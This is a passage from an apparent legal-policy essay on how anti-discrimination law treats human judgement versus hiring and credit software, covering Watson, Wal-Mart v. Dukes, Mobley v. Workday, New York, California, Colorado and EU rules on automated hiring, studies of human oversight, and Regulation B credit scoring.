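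Rose summarizes the statistics in her case, which the bank did not dispute. Black people made up 21 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of those offered jobs, so a black applicant was less than one-fifth as likely as other applicants to get an offer. Supervisors also gave black employees lower ratings, which cost them an average of $46 a month in pay. A vice president of the bank testified that black employees performed as well as white ones and that he could not explain the lower ratings.

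The trial court instead compared the bank's workforce with the population of the metropolitan area and found no gap in hiring. It accepted the bank's reasons for its promotion decisions and dismissed Watson's claim. The appeals court agreed, holding that only intentional discrimination mattered when an employer used discretion.

At the Supreme Court, each side warned that employers would change their behaviour if it lost. Watson argued that if disparate impact applied only to objective tests, employers would adopt subjective methods with the same effects. The bank and the federal government replied that employers could not validate a supervisor's judgement and would adopt secret racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

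In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that disparate impact extends to personal judgement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that the opposite rule would have let employers easily make *Griggs* almost meaningless. She used Duke Power as her example. If the company had kept its diploma requirement and its test but added a brief interview with each candidate, its selection system would have mixed objective and subjective criteria, and such a system would generally count as subjective. The company could then have given the test score almost as much weight as it liked and escaped a disparate impact claim, as long as the test did not settle the result by itself.

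A manager's quick sign-off on a software output could serve the same purpose as that brief interview. Some recent hiring statutes give employers a reason to add one, because they cover only software that plays a large enough part in the decision.

O'Connor also reasoned that a manager's judgement can have the same effects as a biased test. Someone at the bank had apparently told Watson that the teller's job involved "a lot of money ... for blacks to have to count." The U.S. Supreme Court thought such a remark might not prove intent to discriminate but did suggest the kind of stereotype that could influence a promotion without anyone admitting it, even to themselves.

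The justices then split over what employers would have to prove. O'Connor and three others took the bank's warning about quotas seriously. A bank can compare test scores with later job performance, but it can hardly do the same for tact, loyalty or common sense. These justices feared that an employer with no affordable way to defend its managers' decisions would make sure its hiring numbers looked right and describe the policy in euphemisms.

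They proposed several safeguards. An applicant would have to identify the particular practice that caused the gap and support the claim with substantial statistics. They admitted that identifying the practice could be harder when it was subjective. The employer would only have to produce evidence of a business reason, and the final burden of proof would stay with the applicant. They also said that employers would often find it easier to justify personal judgement than a standardized test, since many jobs plainly require qualities that no test measures.

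Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, thought this would bring back the incentive the Court had just removed. If employers could defend vague criteria more easily than precise ones, they would abandon neutral selection methods "for the shelter of vague generalities." He argued that unclear criteria should make an employer's task harder, because a judge cannot tell whether they relate to the job. One of the white employees whom the bank promoted over Watson, allegedly in part for his supervisory experience, was rated only "close to being 'competent'" six months later and soon resigned.

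Blackmun also disputed the claim that personal judgement could not be validated. The American Psychological Association had told the Court that psychologists could study interviews and ratings with the same methods they used for written tests. An employer could also offer expert testimony or its own past results. If he was right, the quota problem was smaller than O'Connor feared, because employers had a lawful way to defend themselves, although it would cost them money.

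The following year, in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, a majority adopted much of O'Connor's approach. Congress reversed its central part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Since then, employers have had to prove the business necessity defence, whether they use a test or an interview. The act still requires applicants to identify the practice responsible, but it lets them challenge a whole decision process if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

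### The same law, but different chances of proof

The same disparate impact rule has legally applied to tests and personal judgement for more than thirty years. But a gap is harder to find and prove when it comes from many separate personal decisions, as in the earlier example of ten managers, than when it comes from one recorded rule.

The difference matters most when people try to sue together. A worker who lost one promotion may have too little at stake to justify paying for a statistical expert, and one decision is weak evidence of a pattern. A group can share the cost and combine its data, but only if a court agrees that its members have enough in common.

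In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a lawsuit on behalf of about 1.5 million women. They argued that Wal-Mart had let local managers decide pay and promotions with little guidance, and that the managers had favoured men. Women filled about 70 percent of the company's hourly jobs but only a third of its management jobs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the women could not sue as a class because nothing connected the managers' many separate decisions.

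Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, described Wal-Mart's approach as "a policy against having uniform employment practices." He accepted, citing *Watson*, that managers' discretion can be unlawful in principle, but did not think this gave every woman in the company the same claim. He also observed that Wal-Mart had no testing procedure or companywide evaluation method for the women to challenge. A shared test might therefore have helped them stay together as a class. The dissenting justices thought the discretion was itself the common practice, because the company had chosen to leave so much to managers who might share the same biases.

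The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, and women could still sue individually or in smaller groups. But the ruling made it harder to sue a large employer over separate decisions by many managers than over a single procedure, even if both produced the same gap between men and women.

*Mobley v. Workday* is an early test of how courts will treat shared hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them.

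In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged forty and over. Workday argued that the applicants and the employers differed too much for a collective action. Lin found that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

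Legal differences between the two cases make them an imperfect comparison of people and software. The women at Wal-Mart had to meet the strict requirements for a class action, which includes everyone who does not opt out. Mobley's age claim uses a procedure with a lenient early test, and each person has to opt in. Lin's order was preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday could still seek to break up the group later. Two federal appeals courts outside California have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Still, Lin relied on the kind of common practice that Scalia could not find at Wal-Mart.

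### Can software make discrimination easier to find?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that well-regulated algorithms could expose discrimination that people now conceal. A manager who rejects a woman can give a plausible reason afterwards, and may believe it, but nobody can test that reason by rerunning the manager's decision with a man's name on the same file.

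An algorithm leaves more to examine because its designers must choose an outcome to predict, the data it learns from and the information it may use about each applicant. Suppose a company trains a program to predict which salespeople will bring in the most revenue, but managers have always given men the best sales territories. An investigator can see that revenue partly measures the managers' favouritism. The investigator can also change one detail in an application, rerun the program and compare the scores.

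Kleinberg and colleagues say this argument holds only if rules require companies to keep the necessary records and let outsiders examine them. A rejected applicant usually has neither the program nor its training data, and a vendor may resist disclosing them by calling them trade secrets. Changing an applicant's sex in the file reveals little if the program relies on other details that closely track sex, such as a gap in employment. Investigators can compare the scores of men and women as groups, but they still have to decide whether a difference reflects the requirements of the job.

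As in the warehouse example, a company may expect to pay more in discrimination claims over a program than over its managers, even if the program discriminates less, because the program leaves more evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument gives society a good reason to prefer software that outsiders can inspect, but it gives the company one only if the law also makes managers' errors easier to detect or reduces some other cost of using the software.

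### What managers' discretion costs

The effect of unequal scrutiny also depends on which method chooses better workers. Autor and Scarborough studied a retail company that moved from informal hiring to test-based screening in 1,363 stores between June 1999 and June 2000. Because stores adopted the test at different times, the two researchers could compare changes at stores that had it with changes at stores still waiting for it.

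Under the old system, applicants filled in a paper form and the store manager interviewed those who looked promising. Under the new one, they used an electronic kiosk that added a 100-item personality test, which took about twenty minutes. The manager received a percentile score and a colour: green for the top half, yellow for the next quarter and red for the lowest quarter. Managers still did the interviews and made the final choice, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone marked red, and fewer than 1 percent of hires came from that group.

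The new hires stayed 10 to 12 percent longer. The median job at this company lasted 99 days, so the gain was roughly ten days, which is modest but useful to a business that constantly has to replace people. Autor and Scarborough treat length of employment as a measure of productivity, though it does not capture how well someone worked.

The racial composition of the company's hires did not measurably change, even though minority applicants scored significantly lower on the test. Workers from minority and majority groups both stayed longer. Autor and Scarborough explain that a test reduces minority hiring if it gives managers a less favourable picture of minority applicants than they already had from interviews. If it mainly helps managers tell stronger candidates from weaker ones within each group, hiring can improve without shifting from one group to another. They conclude that both the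 test and the informal screening were probably unbiased.

That conclusion is less certain than the hiring result. It relies on a theoretical model and covers one company filling low-wage jobs. Group differences tend to be smaller on personality tests than on the intelligence tests at issue in *Griggs*. The new system also added criminal background checks, so the personality test may not account for the entire gain.

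Since managers kept the final decision, Autor and Scarborough could not say whether the company would have done better by giving them less discretion. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined that question at 15 companies that used a similar test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it. Managers could ignore the test results, and some often did, for example by hiring an applicant marked yellow when one marked green was available.

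Managers who made more exceptions to the test had hires who left sooner. If those managers had useful information that the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Hoffman and colleagues also found that green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. They suggest that many managers were mistaken or had their own preferences, and that companies might do better by limiting managers' freedom to overrule the test.

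A manager may reasonably care about qualities other than length of service, such as how an applicant treats customers. The jobs were also fairly uniform and easy to measure, which favours a test, unlike the job of a school principal. Neither study examined what employers do when the law makes a test riskier to use, but they suggest roughly what an employer in this kind of business would lose by going back to interviews alone.

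### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, gave disparate impact a lower priority. In it, he argued that disparate impact liability keeps employers from hiring on merit and skill because they fear that a sound selection method will produce unequal results. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left the people who had filed them to sue on their own. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's selection guidelines added a constitutional argument about racial pressure on employers, similar to the fear of hidden quotas that Justice O'Connor expressed in 1988.

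On its own, this retreat favours software, because a statistical claim is the main way to challenge a program that nobody designed to discriminate. In the warehouse example, each decision cost the company 35 dollars with audited software and 27 with a manager, and applicants could prove half of the software's harmful errors. If weaker enforcement cut that share to below 10 percent and nothing else changed, the audited software would become cheaper than the manager. Weaker enforcement would also make it cheaper to use a program that decides badly.

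Intentional discrimination remains illegal whether a person or a program makes the decision, but it seems easier to prove against a manager, who may have made a revealing remark or written an email, because a program has no motive to uncover. An employer that knowingly chose a program because it excluded older women would still be liable. Without disparate impact claims, it would be much harder to hold an employer liable if it had bought a popular product and never checked the results.

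Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. In *Mobley*, a private case, the collective action rests on the federal age law, but Mobley also brought a disparate impact claim under Title VII, which Lin allowed to go forward in July 2024. Lawyers who have to choose cases without the government's help may prefer to challenge one widely used program, with many possible clients and a central set of records, rather than hundreds of managers who each made a few decisions. If the EEOC also completes its plan to stop collecting workforce data, it will lose one of the few routine records that can reveal a pattern in managers' decisions, while software vendors will still have their logs. For an employer, using software could then carry less risk of federal enforcement than before, but still more risk of private lawsuits than relying on managers' judgement.

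## Hiring laws that apply only when software does most of the deciding

Title VII applies to any method of selecting workers, but whether a newer law on hiring software applies often depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. An employer can therefore avoid these laws without giving up its software by adding a human step, like the brief interview in Justice O'Connor's *Watson* example, or by saying that a person already in the process makes the decision.

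Adding a human reviewer can be very cheap. Suppose software rejects 460 applicants and the employer pays a recruiter $40 an hour to look over the rejections. Spending five minutes on each file would take about 38 hours and cost roughly $1,500. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 77 minutes and cost about $50, or 11 cents per applicant. If both kinds of review qualify for a legal exemption, or if nobody outside the company can tell them apart, an employer that only wants the exemption will choose the ten-second review.

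### One ranking tool under five laws

The warehouse company advertises for supervisors again, and 500 people apply. A machine-learning program scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A recruiter who can see the scores reads the top 40 résumés, calls some of the applicants and sends ten names to the hiring manager. Nobody opens the other 460 résumés. In its written policy, the company calls the score "one factor among several."

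The table assumes that the company is large and hires in all four places.

| Law | Applies from | Does it cover this tool? | What could take the tool outside the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes, if the score alone decides whose résumé the recruiter reads | Giving another criterion at least as much weight as the score |
| California's privacy rules | January 2027 | Probably, for the 460 unread applications | Having a trained recruiter with authority analyse every application |
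| California, SB 947 | July 2027 | No, because it concerns discipline and firing | Not applicable |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Yes, unless the company can show that the score did not matter | Evidence of an independent review of each applicant |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 for hiring tools | Yes, because ranking applicants is a form of profiling | Replacing the ranking with a narrow clerical task |

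### New York City and the weight of a score

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish the results by race and sex, and tell applicants that the tool is being used. The city set no limit on how large a gap between groups an audit may find, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

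The law covers machine-learning tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, defined that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered only if it does one of the following:

- relies on a score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

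The warehouse company seems to meet the first condition, because its recruiter chose which 40 files to open by score alone. But the company could tell its recruiter to choose the 40 by score and years of experience, weighted equally. The score would then no longer outweigh every other criterion, and the company could consider itself exempt. Another employer might give the score a weight of 30 percent and seven other criteria 10 percent each. The law would cover that employer, even though the score counts for less in its decisions than in the warehouse company's. In most companies these weights exist only in a recruiter's head, so regulators can't check them.

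In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. About five months after it took effect, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

A missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. The employer might have used no hiring software, decided that its tool fell outside the definition, never heard of the law, or still been looking for an auditor. Some employers could have completed an audit but withheld it to avoid legal trouble. Others might have posted it where the students did not find it. Employers could also lawfully send their notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that some employers comply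 but cannot prove that any of the others do not.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in the city are fair, since an employer with a worse result had good reason not to publish it. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one.

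Wright and colleagues also point out that no law makes employers disclose bias among their human reviewers. An applicant who reads an audit of the software and would prefer a person's judgement has no similar information about the human reviewers. Employers usually don't have to offer human review anyway.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working under the law between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Two employers could buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed an audit, because coverage depended on how they organized their hiring. The definition also leaves out software whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

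These interviews explain more directly than the website survey how an employer could leave the law's scope. But most of the interviewees sell or study audits, and they know more about the employers that approached them than about the rest. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public debate over the city's rules through civil society organizations.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the silence in the earlier survey was therefore probably non-compliance, although the auditors' cases are not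 proven violations.

### Why the New York figures cannot measure switching

The students could find no posted audit for 373 of the 391 employers in the survey, but they would have found the same thing whether or not the law had moved work from software to people. Suppose 300 of those employers had used ranking software before July 2023. If they had all gone back to reading every résumé, the law would have moved a great deal of work to people. If they had all kept the software and decided that its score was not their most important criterion, the law would have changed little except the wording of their policies. They could also all have known that the law covered them and ignored it.

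To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to know who used the tools before and after the law took effect, and how much weight they gave the scores. Vendors' customer records could show who used the tools, but the law places no duties on vendors. Finding out how much the scores mattered would require watching recruiters at work or comparing their decisions with the scores.

Weak enforcement also makes New York a poor test of the incentive to switch, since an employer that expects no one to ask for the audit can ignore the law. The low number of audits shows that the law reached few employers in practice, but not how employers would respond if they expected enforcement.

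### California and the European Union

California's new privacy rules apply to automated decisions in hiring from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

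The warehouse recruiter may meet this standard for the 40 applicants at the top of the list. The decisions about the other 460 probably count as automated, since nobody looked at their files. The company could argue that the recruiter was involved in the hiring round as a whole, but the recruiter made no judgement about those 460 people.

Avoiding California's rules should therefore take more work than avoiding New York's. The company would need someone to analyse all 500 applications, and ten seconds per file would hardly be enough. If the company did this properly, applicants would get much of what the rules are meant to secure, even though the company was exempt. European data protection law has a comparable threshold for "solely automated" decisions.

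Smaller employers may be exempt however they use hiring software. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A covered employer must explain its tool to applicants in advance and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. It need not offer either option if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate.

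SB 947 will not help the rejected applicants, since it concerns discipline and firing. It would matter if the company used similar software on its own employees, for instance to flag supervisors for dismissal.

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, checks past decisions for unusual patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for a person to assess.

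The warehouse company could not use this exception for its ranking, even though a recruiter reads the top 40 files. A system in a high-risk category always remains high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work. A program that only converted résumés to a standard format would have a much better case for exemption. Under the Act, the software's provider makes the initial judgement and must document it, so an employer cannot exempt a ranking tool by describing its own procedures differently.

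The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado has gone further than New York City or California in making employers prove that a person made the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies only when software "materially influences" a decision about a job or another important matter, such as a loan or a home. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), that law would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care.

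Software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by constraining the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The act also excludes calculators, spell-checkers and tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review.

The warehouse ranking meets both conditions for the 460 applicants whose applications went unread, because their position on the list was the only reason nobody read them. The case of an applicant ranked 30th, whose résumé the recruiter read in full and then rejected, is harder to judge. Even the recruiter may not know whether a score of 71 made an ordinary résumé look worse or whether they would have rejected that person anyway.

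The Colorado General Assembly let the attorney general resolve such cases with presumptions, and the attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026. Under Rule 6.2 as adopted, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a score, ranking or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer that wants to stay outside the law then has to rebut the presumption with evidence.

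The evidence concerns what the decision-maker did and was able to do. The employer can show that this person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had enough expertise in the subject.

It can also show that it made a decision that departed from the output.

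Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score, the presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager consults only a ranked list and hires whoever is at the top.

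The warehouse company would therefore need some record of the recruiter's work on the applicant ranked 30th, such as notes on the résumé or a log of how long the file was open. It has no such record for the 460. Even if the company argued that the presumption did not apply to them because nobody had reviewed their scores, the act's definition would still cover a ranking that decided the outcome.

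If a New York employer says nothing about its hiring process, outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies to it. In Colorado, an employer that says nothing is covered once the decision-maker has seen the software's score. This difference matters because only the employer can readily find out how long its recruiter spent on a file.

### What coverage costs a Colorado employer

A covered employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent notice on its website. After rejecting someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can ask for details such as the tool's name and the sources of the personal data it used, and can have factual errors in that data corrected, but not the score itself. The employer must keep compliance records for at least three years. The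 act does not require a bias audit.

Applicants can also request "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable." The Colorado General Assembly defined such review more strictly than most legislatures have. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits and main factors. They must consider the relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output." Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 45 days to finish the review and do not allow AI to assist in it. The rules also set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

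The act gives none of these rights to an applicant whom a manager rejected without software. An employer can therefore still avoid the act's requirements by dropping the software altogether, even if its managers decide carelessly.

An employer may also be able to avoid the act by changing what the software produces. Instead of a score, a language model could write a neutral paragraph about each applicant for the recruiter to read. The act would not cover a model used only to summarize. Calling an applicant "a weak match" would probably count as a recommendation. But even a summary that gives the recruiter no score to distrust can hurt an applicant, for example by leaving out their two years of night-shift experience.

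### The dispute over the presumption

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the presumption before the attorney general adopted it. Under an October draft, a score that the decision-maker had reviewed counted as influential if it was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that this rule confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw's objection is that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so employers would be worse off for using accurate software.

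Exempting decisions that recruiters make independently of the software makes sense, but a regulator can't identify those decisions from the results alone. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 80 of 100 applicants, and a careful recruiter who never saw the scores would have rejected the same 80, so the scores changed nothing. A recruiter who simply approved all 100 of the tool's recommendations would also have rejected those 80. The regulator therefore needs evidence of how the recruiter reviewed the applicants, which the careful recruiter's employer is well placed to keep.

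Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes much of the incentive to conduct human review. Whether it does depends on what employers would do without the presumption. If properly reviewing and documenting a file costs $4 and the duties that come with coverage cost $2 per applicant, a company will accept coverage and may let the score decide. Exempting every decision that involves a human would give the company a reason to add a reviewer, but it could spend 11 cents on one who did almost nothing. The Chamber's own proposal was stricter, and would have made coverage depend on factors such as the decision-maker's authority, understanding and independent review. The adopted rules treat many of these factors as evidence for the employer, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who should have to prove them.

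The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked Colorado to exempt software that applies fixed rules written by people, such as a cut-off score, arguing that such tools involve no discretion. This argument is weaker, because Duke Power's diploma requirement involved no discretion either, and it excluded black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the Chamber complained more broadly that Colorado's definitions cover more ordinary business activity than those in California, Connecticut or the EU's data protection law.

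Consumer groups, by contrast, asked for stronger rules. In July, the privacy organization EPIC (2026), together with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, answered the state's questions about how to define "materially influence". The three groups repeated the request in October, when EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's rules are demanding, but the state may not enforce them much. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue. An employer generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act in the first year, assuming the department would need an additional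 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

Enforcement is on hold for now. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier Colorado law, and that the resulting suspension also affects its replacement. According to Staney, a court order keeps the suspension in place until two weeks after the judge's decision, and the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December. The act still takes effect on January 1, 2027.

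Existing discrimination law remains in force. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination statute, and the court must divide fault between the employer and the software's developer according to each one's share in the violation. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Rebutting the presumption frees the employer from the new notices and reviews but not from such a lawsuit. An employer's records could even help the applicant, for instance if they showed that a recruiter spent five minutes on men's files and one minute on women's.

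From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many employers it has given time to correct violations. The report does not have to include how many employers considered themselves exempt, so Colorado could end up with the same gap in evidence as New York.

### Whether the added person changes the result

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a person's involvement changes the decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) tested that assumption against the research on how people use automated advice. Green reviewed 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, stressed that officials could overrule the software, or required officials' involvement to be "meaningful." He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these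 policies require. They often defer to poor recommendations, and when they overrule the software, they frequently make the decision worse.

Green also objects that the policies can make things worse by making faulty software look legitimate. An agency can defend a tool by pointing to the official who signs off on its output, and then blame that official when the tool fails. Green was writing about government, but a threshold in a hiring law creates much the same risk. Once a recruiter's involvement takes the tool outside the law, nobody has to audit it, and the applicant is left with a human review that may not catch its errors.

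In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no racial group, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed the recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took an implicit association test were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

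The 90 percent figure is the top of the range, and choosing candidates in an online study has none of the consequences of choosing a colleague. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul and colleagues instead ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own biases still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

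So the quality of the software mattered more in that experiment than the presence of a reviewer, which is a problem for any law that stops requiring scrutiny of the software once a reviewer is present. Colorado's evidence requirements address part of the problem. A recruiter with time, authority and the full application at least has the means to notice an error, unlike one who approves a file every ten seconds. Neither experiment tested a review that met all of Colorado's conditions, so such a review might work better.

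One item on Colorado's list could work against the others. If departing from the score helps an employer avoid coverage, the employer has a reason to encourage some departures for the record. A recruiter who occasionally overrules the ranking may be using independent judgement but choosing worse candidates, as many managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study seem to have done. The recruiter may also only be creating evidence that someone was paying attention.

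## Credit: explaining and validating scores and personal judgements

The hiring laws in the previous section apply only if software does enough of the deciding, but US lending law has covered both people and software since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The official interpretations from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2014), apply the Act and the regulation to every method of evaluating credit, whether a lender relies on judgement or on a scoring system. A lender therefore can't escape the law by adding or removing a loan officer. But Regulation B still gives scoring systems and loan officers different permissions, and they are treated even more differently in bank supervision and in European data protection law.

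### What a score may use and what an officer may use

Lenders may not discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Age is the only one of these that a lender may use directly to predict repayment, and only in an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. In testimony, the Federal Reserve (2010) summarized the four conditions for such a system:

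- It rests on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
- Its purpose is to calculate credit risk for a legitimate business reason, such as reducing losses on bad debts.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically.

Regulation B calls everything else a "judgmental system", including both a loan officer's judgement and software that nobody has validated. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the distinction exists only to settle how a lender may use age. A lender can legally automate decisions with an unvalidated program if the program ignores age.

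| | Validated scoring system | Judgmental system |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's age | May earn or lose points, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group | Relevant only to some other element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last |
| Income from public assistance | May not serve as a predictor | Relevant only to some other element of creditworthiness |
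| Proof that the method predicts repayment | Required, and repeated over time | Not required |

The examples in CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* show that the officer's permission is narrow, because each assessment has to concern the individual applicant's circumstances. An officer may not reject someone for being 60, but may ask how soon the applicant will retire and whether retirement income will cover the payments. If an elderly applicant wants a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down, the officer may consider whether selling the house would cover the debt if the applicant died early, and may ask for a larger deposit.

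The different treatment makes sense because a lender can check whether 25-year-olds in its records defaulted more often than 45-year-olds, but nobody can check an officer's general impression of young people in the same way. A validated system assigns points for age based on those records. Regulation B thus rewards a lender for accepting more scrutiny by letting it use an otherwise prohibited variable. The reward is small because age is one variable among many and a lender can do without it.

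CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule amending the regulation, requires a lender to review its scoring system often enough to know that it still predicts risk, but sets no fixed interval for validation. The lender could calculate the share of late payers in each score band, or check whether recent applicants differ from those in the original data. A lender that buys a system built on many lenders' data must still validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

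Such checks reveal only mistaken approvals. A lender soon learns which approved borrowers defaulted, but rarely whether the people it refused would have repaid. This gap affects decisions by officers and scores alike, and it matters most to the people refused, who depend largely on the reasons the lender gives them.

### One refusal, explained both ways

After refusing credit, a lender must send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards or saying that the applicant did not reach its qualifying score is not specific enough.

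A 64-year-old man applies for an $18,000 loan to buy a used car. The lender's validated scorecard, invented for this example, has five factors and a pass mark of 200.

| Factor | His points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Age of automobile | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 30 | 10 |
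| Applicant's age | 25 | 20 | None |
| **Total** | **145** | **205** | |

Lenders may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed. Here the main reasons would be his card balances and the age of the car. Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* quotes the official interpretations, which use a car's age as an example of a factor the lender must disclose "even if the relationship of that factor to predicting creditworthiness may not be clear". The lender may give only factors that the system scored, and it must not leave out a principal one.

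The notice is accurate but not very helpful. If the man reduced his card balances and chose a newer car, bringing both factors up to the average, he would gain 50 points and reach 195, and the lender would still refuse him. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell him how far he fell short or what would have been enough.

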